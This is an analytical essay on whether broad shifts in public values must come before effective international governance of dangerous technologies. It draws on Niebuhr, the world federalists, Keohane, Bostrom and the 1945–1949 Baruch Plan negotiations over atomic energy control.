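# Public Values and International Technology Governance: Whether Values Must Change First

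## What the question asks and how past cases can test it

International governance of a technology consists of rules that several states accept about what they, or the firms within their borders, may build, test, sell or use. States have made such rules for nuclear tests, biological weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. People who study these agreements disagree about what sustains them, mainly about whether states could agree to restrict a dangerous technology, and keep to the agreement, without any change in what their citizens care about.

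The values-first view holds that international rules on technology need a broad change in public values beforehand to be effective or durable. On the institutions-first view, rules and incentives can work with the values people already have, and may change those values later. Both views have serious defenders. Cases since 1945 can help in choosing between them if the terms are clearly defined, because "the public wanted it" can mean several things.

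### Values, opinions and norms

Public values are broad, lasting priorities that much of a population holds, such as concern for foreigners or for future generations. Psychologists distinguish values from attitudes. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes values as abstract guiding principles that apply across situations, and attitudes as judgements of one particular thing. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used model treats concern for others (equality, broad-mindedness) as conflicting with power and achievement, and experiments that strengthen one tend to weaken the other.

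People in most countries already rank benevolence first and power last, with equality and security high on the list, but they differ over what those values require. When researchers asked people in Brazil, India and Britain for examples of equality, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay, and others of ending racism. A change in values could therefore mean that people rank their values differently, or that they extend an existing value to people they used to leave out, such as the citizens of a rival state. Either would count as a change in values under the values-first view if it were widespread and lasting.

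The policy scholar Barry Bozeman uses "public values" in a narrower sense, to mean a society's near-consensus about rights, duties and the principles of policy. John Nelson explains the idea in *What Do We Want From AI?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026). For example, over 90% of the Americans in Bozeman's survey endorsed free speech and physical safety. People who agree on these values may still rank them differently, and the ranking is what matters when a treaty requires sacrifices.

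Issue opinion is what people say about one policy or technology, and it can change while their values stay the same. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, showed 1,219 Americans various arguments against the UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The US government's criticisms, especially those about security and institutions, raised opposition most. A few paragraphs of official argument are unlikely to have changed anyone's lasting priorities. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to control atomic energy, likewise describes public support for radical schemes as broad but sometimes tenuous.

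A norm is a shared expectation, among officials or the public, about what may and may not be done. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, gives the standard wording as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". The phrase "actors with a given identity" allows for norms that diplomats or generals share but most voters have never heard of. Nobody can observe a norm directly, but researchers can infer one from how people justify going against it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point to American officials who felt obliged to explain why their country still needed landmines in Korea. The officials would not have needed to explain this if there had been no norm against the mines. The mines stayed, which is why Finnemore and Sikkink measure a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to influence.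 A taboo is a norm so strong that people reject a breach without weighing its advantages and disadvantages.

A voter may want nuclear weapons banned but rank national advantage above everything else. Her support for the ban is an issue opinion that her values don't back, so she will withdraw it once the ban puts her country at a disadvantage. Her country's diplomats may hold to a norm against using the weapons whatever she thinks.

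Voters with such mixed views are common. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) reports a June 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries. Three questions measured support for nuclear deterrence: whether the United States should answer a nuclear attack on an ally with nuclear weapons, whether it should do the same after a conventional attack, and whether the respondent's own country should build nuclear weapons or add to its stock. Three more measured support for disarmament by asking about the morality of using nuclear weapons, cuts to the American arsenal and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In every country, a majority supported at least one deterrence position and at least one disarmament position. The paper offers more than one explanation. People may want disarmament for others and deterrence for themselves, much as some want lower taxes for themselves and public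 services that other people pay for. Or they may prefer disarmament and accept deterrence as a fallback. Only the first group resembles the voter above, and the survey does not show how large that group is.

### What counts as success

International governance is effective if its rules lead states or firms to act differently than they otherwise would have. Compliance alone is weak evidence of this. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked almost perfect but the treaties had almost no effect. Former Soviet states met many of their environmental obligations in the 1990s because their economies had collapsed.

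A rule can also change behavior when most people break it. Most drivers exceed speed limits, yet limits seem to slow traffic. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a rule of "reasonable" speed, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first few months. So neither a violation by one party nor full compliance by all shows whether a treaty has worked. That requires an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty, which is always partly a guess. Helm and Sprinz's *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* also compares the actual result with the best one the parties could have reached together. By these two measures, a treaty can have a real effect and still fall far short of what was possible.

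Durable governance is effective governance that survives changes in leaders, interests and security conditions. How long an agreement has lasted is a poor measure of whether it can survive such changes. The Soviet example suggests that compliance that depends on a slump may end when the slump does. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which Washington and Moscow gave up a whole class of missiles, ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew, even though two thirds of Americans had opposed leaving, according to *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*, a University of Maryland survey.

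### Three claims of different strength

The strong claim is that a broad change in public values is a necessary precondition for effective agreement on a dangerous technology, meaning that no such agreement comes about unless values change first.

A more careful claim is that values must change first only for governance that is durable or very intrusive. On this view, states might manage a modest ban with the values their citizens have now, but not a ban that must outlast a war scare or one that sends foreign inspectors into laboratories and company records. This durability claim combines two separate ideas, since a treaty might last sixty years because it requires so little. If no value change preceded such a treaty, it would count against the idea that lasting rules need new values, but not against the idea that intrusive rules do.

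The weak claim is that value change may make agreements more likely or harder to undo, but that states can reach and keep them without it. Someone who thinks institutions come first can accept this without giving up anything important, so the main dispute is over the two claims that value change is necessary.

### How a single case can refute a claim

The political scientist Douglas Dion (2011) explains the logic of necessary and sufficient conditions in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese version of a 1998 article. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows it. If V is prior value change and G is effective governance, necessity means P(V | G) = 1, so value change came before every effective agreement. Sufficiency means P(G | V) = 1, so effective governance always follows value change.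 Testing for necessity requires different evidence from testing for sufficiency.

| | Effective governance | No effective governance |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed beforehand | Fits the strong claim, does not prove it | Value change is not sufficient |
| Values did not change beforehand | Refutes the strong claim | Fits the strong claim, and rival explanations too |

Only a case in the bottom left cell can falsify the strong claim. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, says a single case can be enough if measurement error is low, and takes "falsify" to mean a large drop in confidence. It must be clear both that the treaty changed behaviour and that public values had not changed. A defender of the strong claim can dispute either point, most likely by arguing that the treaty only recorded what states already intended to do.

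Failed agreements are weaker evidence than they seem about whether values must change first. If an agreement collapsed even though values had changed, value change was not sufficient. The values-first side can accept this, because it claims that value change is necessary. Richard Lebow missed this distinction. He listed four necessary conditions for deterring an adversary, found that eight of the thirteen crises he studied met them, and concluded that deterrence theory was wrong. As Dion points out, those eight crises show only that the conditions do not guarantee success. When an agreement collapsed without a change in values, military rivalry or poor verification (the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement) might explain the collapse just as well.

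Could a run of favourable cases prove the strong claim? Dion uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For a run of n successes, all with prior value change, it gives

confidence = p / (p + (1 − p) × aⁿ)

where p is the confidence one starts with, and a is how often value change would precede an agreement even if it were not necessary. With p and a both at one half, one supporting case raises confidence from 50% to 67%, and five raise it above 95%. That sounds encouraging for small studies. But with a at 0.9 the number needed is nearly thirty.

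The higher values of a are probably the realistic ones here, because public values are always shifting somewhere, and a historian who looks for a humanitarian turn in the decades before a treaty will usually find one. At a = 0.8, seven successes out of seven would raise a starting belief of 50% only to about 83%. Mahoney (2012) makes the same point in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*. He calls this kind of test a hoop test. Failing it rules a hypothesis out, but passing it adds little support if the test is easy to pass. A loose definition of value change makes this test very easy to pass.

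The durability claim can be tested the same way, but on fewer cases, since few agreements have been through enough shocks to count as durable and fewer still are very intrusive. If no highly intrusive regime has ever worked, the claim about intrusion is untested rather than confirmed. The weak claim is about likelihood, so no single case can refute it.

Even if the general claim that values must change first were refuted, a narrower version could also survive. Levy notes that there may be several paths to an outcome, and that a condition may be necessary on one path but not on the others. For instance, value change might be essential where nobody can verify compliance but unnecessary where satellites can.

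### The limits of the evidence

This report uses a small, non-random sample of seven cases as evidence: the failed plan for international control of atomic energy (1945–1949), the nuclear test ban of 1963, the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the campaigns against landmines and autonomous weapons, and artificial intelligence from 2023 to 2026.

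Choosing cases non-randomly is less of a problem than it may seem, because testing whether a change in values is necessary requires looking for successes. But choosing a success because its public campaign is famous biases the sample toward cases in which public feeling had changed.

Measuring values is a worse problem. There are hardly any opinion polls from before the 1930s, and a poll about a bomb or a treaty records opinions on that issue, from which we can only infer values. Comparing answers across subjects partly solves this. Hanel and colleagues report that people who value equality and broad-mindedness also tend to view immigrants and equal rights for disadvantaged groups more favorably. So if a public had come to care more about foreigners, its answers should have shifted on several subjects at once. If they shifted only on nuclear tests, a change of opinion on that issue is the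 better explanation.

Values may also have shifted long before negotiations began, perhaps after the First World War or earlier. A handful of cases cannot rule this out. But defending the values-first view this way would weaken it considerably. If the change that made agreements possible was already complete by 1945, states would not need another one now, and the answer to the opening question would be yes.

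To keep the cases comparable, Levy recommends what the political scientist Alexander George called structured, focused comparison: the researcher fixes a set of questions in advance and puts the same ones to every case. Dates matter a great deal in the answers, because an agreement can change values as well as follow from them. So does the identity of the people who decided, since a public can change its mind while the officials in charge pay no attention. The questions are these:

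1. What did the public value before the agreement or the attempt at one, and how good is the evidence?
2. What then changed: public values, issue opinion, norms among officials, or only interests and technology?
3. Did the change come before the decision, during the negotiations or afterwards?
4. Who decided, and did public pressure affect the choice?
5. Did the arrangement alter what states or firms did, compared with what they would have done without it?
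6. Did it survive changes of leader, interest and security conditions?

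## The arguments for and against changing values first

The modern debate over whether values must change before international rules can work began in the 1940s, among people who all wanted to prevent another world war and, after Hiroshima, an atomic one. Physicists, theologians and campaigners for world government disagreed over whether nations must already form a community before common rules can bind them. Later writers have drawn on evolutionary psychology on one side, and game theory and statistics on the other.

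### Einstein's "new type of thinking"

In May 1946 Albert Einstein, chair of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans to ask for money for a public campaign. The campaign was part of the atomic scientists' wider lobbying. *Meeting Einstein's challenge* (Holt, 2015) quotes the telegram's best-known line, that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking".

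In an interview with the journalist Michael Amrine, *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, Einstein argued that a species must adapt when its surroundings change, and that the bomb had changed humanity's. Armies had once given nations some protection, he said, but no city was now safe from a rocket with an atomic warhead, and no radar could stop one. The American lead would not last, because scientists elsewhere would make the same discoveries. He concluded that nations had to give up military competition, and that a world authority, and eventually a world state, had become "necessary for survival".

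Einstein's argument requires less change of heart than the interview's title suggests. It rests mostly on factual beliefs (there is no defence and no lasting secret), and it appeals to survival, which Americans already valued. Someone could accept these facts and reach his conclusion without caring any more about Russians than before, which would be a change of issue opinion. His demand that nations stop seeking safety at one another's expense would require a deeper change, but he did not hold that attitudes must change strictly before institutions. According to Holt, he thought the new attitudes could succeed only if a world government was eventually created.

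Holt reads the appeal as a call for psychological growth. He thinks coping with nuclear weapons takes "systems thinking", the ability to see an arms race as each side reacting to the other instead of as a count of enemy warheads. He reports that only the most mature adults in studies of moral development could think this way, and infers that only a small minority of Americans would embrace world government as a goal.

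Public opinion in the 1940s fits Holt's view badly. Yoder's *The United World Federalists*, a history of the main American campaign for world government, cites a 1946 Gallup poll in which 52% of Americans wanted their country to join in abolishing national armed forces and relying on an international police force to keep the peace, while 24% were opposed. Voters in Massachusetts endorsed world government by nine to one, and in 1948 voters in Connecticut did so by 130,548 to 11,467. Unless maturity was far more common than Holt supposes, people can favour world government without the mature thinking he has in mind.

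The support did not last. The United World Federalists had about 40,000 members in 1951 and 17,000 in 1956, after nationalist groups called the organization subversive and state legislatures withdrew their endorsements. An issue opinion not based on values would fade this way. But the Cold War and McCarthyism could also have silenced people with firm convictions, so the collapse does not show whether the support was based on values.

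Holt doubts that the electorate can change quickly enough, if at all. He finds hope in the times voters have chosen leaders wiser than themselves, such as Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt. This is a considerable retreat from the idea that the public must change first, since it requires voters only to recognise good judgement in someone else.

### Niebuhr against the world federalists

World federalists took Einstein's conclusion literally and wanted an elected world government soon. In November 1946, three members of a committee drafting a world constitution explained the idea on the radio in *The Making of World Government* (Adler, Borgese and Tugwell, 1946). They argued that nobody can enforce a law against a state except by war, so world law must bind individuals directly, which requires a legislature, courts and an executive with real force. They considered the United Nations little more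 than a distinguished discussion group. When Adler asked whether world government was possible, Borgese answered that it was possible because it was necessary.

That does not follow, since people often fail to get what they need. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had already explained why this need might go unmet. He began with how existing nations came to hold together. Each had a core of common ancestry, culture and history, often including a fight against a common enemy. Governments developed to express and perfect this unity, but "they do not create what they must presuppose". Americans tended to believe otherwise because their country seemed to begin with a written constitution. Niebuhr replied that the constitution came at the end of a process, after the colonies had fought a war together and rallied behind the same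 general.

Niebuhr thought that only two things held the world as a whole together, faint universal moral ideals and the fear of anarchy. He thought the fear was stronger than the ideals but weaker than fear of an actual enemy. He also argued that the less a community coheres on its own, the more its rulers must rely on force. A world government would therefore have to sacrifice justice to keep order, and if its rule were unjust enough, people would rebel and end it. So a world government might not last even if someone managed to set one up.

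Niebuhr (1945) did not change his mind after the bomb. In *The Atomic Issue*, he granted that the danger of mutual annihilation ought to persuade nations to take a radical step, but he observed that even small immediate resentments move people more than great but remote dangers.

In *World Government vs. World Community*, Fagley (1946), another Protestant writer, used this argument against the federalists' main hope, that fear of atomic war would dissolve national loyalties. He pointed out that people feared the United States with its stockpile, or the Soviet Union with a future one, but hardly anyone feared atomic war in general. Fears of particular countries drive nations apart. Fear had helped unite the American states, but they feared outside powers, namely Britain, France and Spain. Fagley is closer than Niebuhr to a pure values-first position. He held that a world monopoly of power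 could not bring durable order without "a world community of values", and that human greed and pride lay behind national sovereignty.

Niebuhr thought that history, power and shared values all had to come first. In *Factors of Cohesion* (The Spectator, 1943), he wrote that the community of nations must grow and "cannot be manufactured", and he expected it to grow around the alliance that was winning the war. He insisted that outer checks on a great power never suffice without inner moral ones. But he also wanted statesmen to harness self-interest and look for where it coincides with the general good, which is very close to what the institutions-first side recommends.

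The federalists answered that Niebuhr's side had the order backwards. Yoder quotes Alan Cranston, who in 1950, as president of the United World Federalists, called it a misconception that government works only among like-minded peoples. He said people set up governments because they have to live together and find it hard to do so peacefully.

The philosopher Susanne Langer worked out this reply in detail in *World Law and World Reform* (1951). She agreed with the other side that "our interests are global, our consciences are tribal," but she blamed obsolete institutions. She counted war among them, because governments plan it, pay for it and use it to back their claims. She wanted reformers to aim at a definite event, such as making the World Court's decisions binding, since nobody can tell when a "new sense of brotherhood" has arrived.

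Langer's best example is child labour. Some reformers had tried to make factory owners more compassionate. The ones who succeeded saw that the law treated children as their parents' property, and they went to the voters and the legislatures to change it. Langer thought industrialists in 1951 were probably no better than those of 1800, but the worst of child labour had gone. She expected world law to work in the same way, because "a new political setup creates a new mentality". Rich families stopped building castles when courts and police began to protect their houses, and as far as she knew, no government had ever had to forbid castles.

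The example shows that the people a rule restrains need not improve, but others may still have to. By Langer's own account, the reformers used moral appeals to win over the public, and those voters could press their legislature. States share neither an electorate nor a legislature. Langer also held that police depend far more on public approval than on force. A world police force would therefore need approval from people who, on her theory, would acquire the right attitudes only after living under it. Her partial answer was to reform the existing United Nations in steps, each of which might win support for the next.

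Past mergers of states do not settle the question either. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) responds to the objection that world government is impractical by noting that states formed when warring groups with different cultures came together under a larger authority, and that few people seventy years earlier would have believed in a union of France and Germany. But conquest produced many of those mergers. Niebuhr noted that foreign conquerors first united England and Russia. No one can unite nuclear powers that way. The European Union is a better example for the federalists because its members joined peacefully, though they still make their own decisions on defence.

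The same essay reports that by about 1960 Niebuhr and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau had concluded that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary. Neither man could say how to get one. *World Federalism Reconsidered* (2018), a later defence of the federalists, argues that such realists made their own prophecy come true by persuading everyone that nationalism is too strong to challenge. This may be partly true, but many Americans had not been persuaded in 1949, when the United World Federalists had 720 local chapters and 22 senators backed a resolution in their favour.

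Niebuhr thought a world government was impossible while the world was not yet a community. His argument does not rule out a treaty that bans one kind of test or one family of chemicals, since such a treaty needs no world police and much less common feeling. The argument therefore gives little support to the claim that every effective agreement requires values to change first, but more to the narrower claim that lasting and intrusive governance does.

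### Moral enhancement and the problem of who goes first

Niebuhr considered human egoism permanent. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think people may be able to reduce it and had better try. Their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future* argues for this, and Persson (2012) gives a short version in an article with the same main title. Their argument has four steps.

1. Human moral psychology evolved in small, close-knit societies with primitive technology. People care a great deal about family and acquaintances and much less about strangers. They favour the near future over the distant one, and a thousand deaths do not move them a thousand times as much as one. They also feel more responsible for harm they cause directly than for harm they let happen or contribute to along with millions of others.

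2. It is easier to harm than to benefit. A living body depends on many conditions at once, and removing any of them is enough to kill it. A driver can kill a dozen people by steering into a crowd but will rarely have the chance to save a dozen. Technology has multiplied both powers, and the power to harm has now reached the point where people could end worthwhile life on Earth for good. A few might do it with weapons of mass destruction, or billions together by ruining the climate.

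3. Democracies will not correct the problem by themselves. Governments need votes, and voters have the psychology described in step 1. Foreigners and future generations, who have most to lose, cannot vote. A party that asks for large sacrifices on their behalf will probably lose to one that doesn't.

4. The voters themselves therefore have to change. Persson and Savulescu want better moral education, but they think it has worked slowly over the centuries. They also want research into biomedical means, such as drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. This is what they mean by moral enhancement.

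The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one. Democracies have sometimes imposed costs on voters for the benefit of others, such as through foreign aid, and a law can bind future governments as well as the present one. Even if short-sighted voters make cooperation difficult, it does not follow that only better voters could make it possible.

Moral enhancement also faces what philosophers call a bootstrapping problem, because the people who need enhancing would have to organise it. People too selfish and short-sighted to accept a carbon tax would probably reject a drug that made them readier to accept one, and the least cooperative would have the least interest in taking it. Persson and Savulescu suggested in earlier work that safe enhancements, if anyone developed them, should perhaps be obligatory, like schooling. But a government would have to impose them, and it would need the consent of the same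 voters. The problem is worse between countries, since a state may fear that a gentler population would leave it vulnerable to rivals that had refused the treatment.

The objection does not rule out every kind of moral improvement, because people often want to be better than they are. A smoker may ask a friend to hide the cigarettes, and parents pay for schools that teach children to behave better than the parents do. Someone who cares a little about future generations might choose to care more, and might support a programme that starts with the young more readily than a tax they must pay today.

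This reply successfully defends moral enhancement as a long-term project, but it weakens the claim that values must change first. A worldwide programme to alter people's moral dispositions would be among the most intrusive undertakings governments had ever agreed on. If people with their present values could agree to that, they could presumably agree to a treaty on pathogens, and if they could not, moral enhancement would be unavailable as a remedy.

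### Cooperation with the values people already have

Institutions-first writers start from the self-interest that worried Niebuhr and ask how much cooperation it allows.

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British political theorist, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, while others were drafting world constitutions. He thought federations would fail because they require nations to surrender sovereignty all at once and in public. He proposed functionalism, which meant creating a separate international body for each practical task that countries already share, such as running railways, fighting disease or managing a river. Each body would have only the powers and members its task required. Governments would give up a little control at a time, over matters that arouse little national pride. He expected that as people came to rely on these services, their loyalties would gradually shift to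 the bodies providing them, and war would become more inconvenient and harder to imagine.

Mitrany therefore agreed with Niebuhr that community has to grow, and thought that joint work makes it grow. Fagley, who wanted values to change first, said nearly the same. He expected nations to develop fellowship by fighting common economic and social threats together, and thought this would lead to world government. Moore (2020), in *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence*, judges that Niebuhr too would have welcomed globalisation as a way to increase functional cooperation, though he never expected nations to give up their interests for a higher good. Functionalism becomes weaker as national pride and fear increase. States gain by sharing a postal system whatever they think of each other, but a state that shares its weapons laboratories may lose a war.

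The American political scientist Robert Keohane dealt with self-interest more directly in *After Hegemony* (1984), assuming for the sake of argument that states are rational egoists. He distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each side's selfish policy happens to suit the other, so nobody needs an agreement. Cooperation means that governments adjust their policies to one another, so it arises only where interests partly conflict. Institutions help by making bargains easier to reach and by giving governments information about each other's conduct. They also connect today's dispute to future ones, so that a reputation for cheating does a government more harm.

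A standard result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. In that game each of two sides does best by cheating while the other keeps its word, but both do better by cooperating than by both cheating. Suppose that any cheating ends cooperation for good. Two egoists can then sustain an agreement if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where T is the payoff from cheating a partner who cooperates, R the payoff when both cooperate, and P the payoff when both cheat. The term δ is the weight a side gives to the next round compared with this one, including the chance that there will be a next round. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5, so moderately patient egoists can cooperate. Quick detection helps, because a cheat who is soon caught gains less, which lowers T.

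If T is 50, as it might be for a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever builds it in secret, the threshold rises to 0.96. Hardly any government is that patient, and a state that expects to be conquered if the other side cheats expects no next round.

A change in values would alter the same numbers. Suppose each side comes to value the other's payoff half as much as its own, and a cheated partner gets 0. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.14 in the ordinary case, but only from 0.96 to 0.94 in the decisive case. If the cheated partner instead loses 50, concern for that loss lowers the decisive threshold to 0.87. These payoffs are invented, but they suggest that a moderate increase in concern for foreigners helps most in disputes that self-interested states could often settle anyway.

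Keohane drew his evidence from cooperation on trade, money and oil among rich market economies, most of them allies. His theory explains why these countries could cooperate without first becoming altruists, but it doesn't show that rivals could do the same over weapons. The countries he studied also arguably had much of the community that Niebuhr thought necessary. Keohane has a stronger argument that cooperation can last, because institutions are harder to build than to maintain and so may outlast the power and interests that created them.

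The broadest statistical test of treaties supports the institutions-first side less than one might expect. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies and pooled results from the 82 of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Of the design features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make these treaties more effective.

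This appears to support enforceable rules, such as the trade penalties in the ozone treaty. Trade and finance are also where a partner can most easily retaliate by withdrawing a benefit, which is consistent with Keohane's theory. But states choose when to accept enforcement, and they may do so mainly where they already trust each other or intend to comply. Enforcement would then be partly a result of their willingness. Hoffman and colleagues also found signs that successful treaties worked through socialisation and norms more than through slow legal processes. That fits Langer's belief that institutions form attitudes, though these may be the attitudes of officials rather than the public.

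The review was not designed to test whether values must change first. A single treaty that succeeded without such a change would refute that claim, but the review averages over many treaties, which could hide it. Its results do make it hard to argue that good drafting is enough.

### Bostrom on changing preferences

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how much safer the world would be if people's motives changed. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. He hypothesises that the urn also holds a black ball, a technology that by default devastates any civilisation that discovers it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

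"By default" refers to three features of the present world. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime. No mechanism reliably solves global problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people have a wide range of motives, with a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Changing preferences acts on the third feature, and its effect depends on the kind of danger.

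The first case is a weapon so cheap and simple that almost anyone could use it to kill a million people or more. Halving the number of would-be attackers achieves almost nothing if one attacker is enough to cause devastation, because one of those who remain will do it, but it might prevent devastation that takes a thousand attackers. Nobody knows in advance which kind of weapon will be developed. A future device might let one person kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as roughly equally likely. From this he estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

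Simple arithmetic gives the same figures. Suppose the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere in a range of D tenfold steps, each equally likely. Halving the actual number of attackers then lowers the probability of devastation by

log₁₀ 2 / D ≈ 0.30 / D

as long as the number stays within the range. That is 10 percentage points if the range covers three tenfold steps and 5 if it covers six. The proportional cut depends on the starting point. If devastation was almost certain, 5 points is a cut of about 5%. If it began at 50%, the same 5 points remove a tenth of the risk. Bostrom's pessimism is strongest, then, for the worst technologies. He allows that changing who holds the dangerous power can help for a few years when it still requires a specialised laboratory, since employers can screen the staff.

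Other dangers come from ordinary people responding to ordinary incentives. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He thinks the saving needed to tempt half of humanity is small, perhaps less than 1%. Suppose a great moral awakening doubled it from 1% to 2%. This would prevent disaster only if the action saved people between 1% and 2% of their income, which Bostrom calls a relatively narrow band. Below 1%, too few people would have taken the action even before the awakening, and above 2%, enough people would still take it. He adds that advertisers, religions, schools and social movements already compete to shape people's motives, so even this much change would be hard to bring about.

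This is a good argument against relying on individual restraint, but a weaker one against the values-first view, whose holders mostly want new values so that people will support common rules. Someone who would give up 2 per cent of her income to prevent a catastrophe may still take the harmful action while everyone else does, because her restraint alone would not prevent it. But she might vote for a law that stops everyone. Bostrom's estimates cover only the direct effect of preferences on who does the damage, as he says of the 5 to 10 per cent figure. They do not measure how far a shift in preferences would help a government to pass a law or a treaty to survive an election.

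Bostrom's third kind of danger involves powerful states, for instance when a new weapon rewards whoever strikes first. Such a weapon would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Because only two superpowers or a handful of states may matter, Bostrom concedes that it could be "very helpful" if even a few of them became more peace-loving. He thinks this shift would be difficult, but easier than converting nearly every member of the apocalyptic residual.

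Bostrom generally regards changed preferences as a useful supplement that would give very limited protection. For a general solution, he looks to much stronger global governance and policing thorough enough to stop any individual. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that computers monitor continuously. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He says little about how people would come to accept such a system or how anyone would keep it from becoming tyrannical, difficulties that Niebuhr thought no constitution could remove.

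### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whose values matter. Persson and Savulescu think voters limit what democratic governments can do, so their argument requires a broad change in voters' values. Bostrom's concession requires only that a few powerful states become more peaceable, which might depend on the attitudes of a few hundred officials. Holt hopes voters will choose wise leaders without becoming wise themselves. If officials can make and keep agreements while the public's priorities stay the same, the values-first view is wrong about the public, even if it is right that somebody's attitudes had to change. The federalists' history suggests that public support may also not be enough to change government policy. They had majorities in the polls and a nine-to-one vote in Massachusetts, but their government still did not give up any sovereignty.

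The two sides also tend to argue about arrangements that intrude on states to different degrees. Niebuhr and Fagley attacked plans for a world state with its own police, while Keohane studied bargains over tariffs, currencies and oil. Both sides could be right, since states might trade peacefully with the values they have and still refuse to disarm under a common authority. The federalists disliked modest plans. Adler and colleagues thought a world government that only prevented war could not last, because people stay loyal to a government that serves justice and well-being. Controlling a dangerous technology often requires inspecting laboratories and factories, which is more intrusive than a tariff agreement but less intrusive than a world state. Niebuhr's history of nations and Keohane's study of trade provide little evidence about such inspection.

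The hardest disagreement to settle is whether changes in public values cause new institutions or result from them. Niebuhr held that governments presuppose a community, and Langer held that institutions give attitudes their form and permanence. The order of events can help decide between them. Niebuhr's account is stronger if concern for foreigners rose on several subjects before an agreement, and Langer's is stronger if it rose only after people had lived under the agreement for some years. But values and institutions may also cause each other, as Mitrany and Fagley both believed, with modest cooperation creating the fellowship that makes more ambitious cooperation possible. In that case, a public might need new values before it accepts the most intrusive rules, and might acquire them by living under milder ones.

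## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1945–1949

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international authority took control of the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere. American and Soviet diplomats argued over the offer at the United Nations for more than three years and settled almost nothing. The plan would have put international officials in charge of mines or factories in other countries, so it is a test of intrusive control, about which Niebuhr's history of nations and Keohane's study of trade provide little evidence.

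### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for the US Congress, traces the diplomacy that led to the plan. The United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission on atomic energy in November 1945. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. The United States then needed a policy to present to the commission. Secretary of State James Byrnes assigned the work to a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the government's Tennessee Valley Authority. One of the consultants, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drafted most of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which came out in March 1946.

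Reactors and bombs both require mining and processing uranium, and many of the steps are identical. Inspectors at a national plant would see much the same equipment whatever its owners intended, so the consultants concluded that inspection alone could not work. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every uranium mine, every refinery and every plant making material fit for a bomb. Any national uranium mine would then break the rules, whatever its purpose. States could keep ordinary power reactors, under licence and inspection.

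The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, none would start far ahead of the others. The United States would hand over its plants, materials and bombs in phases, and would keep making bombs until the Authority existed.

One part of the scheme, "denaturing" reactor fuel, was technically unsound. The consultants hoped that adding another isotope would make the fuel hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, objected almost as soon as the report appeared, and denaturing has never worked as the consultants hoped.

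Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. The consultants had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto in such cases. He also left mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet raw materials one of the first steps. Baruch warned in the speech that opened the talks, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon.

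Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. A press report of the time, Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that states would have six months to pass laws punishing violators. A committee would later work out how to check compliance.

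| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Set up the Authority, then transfer American plants and bombs in phases | Survey raw materials, including Soviet ones | Ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
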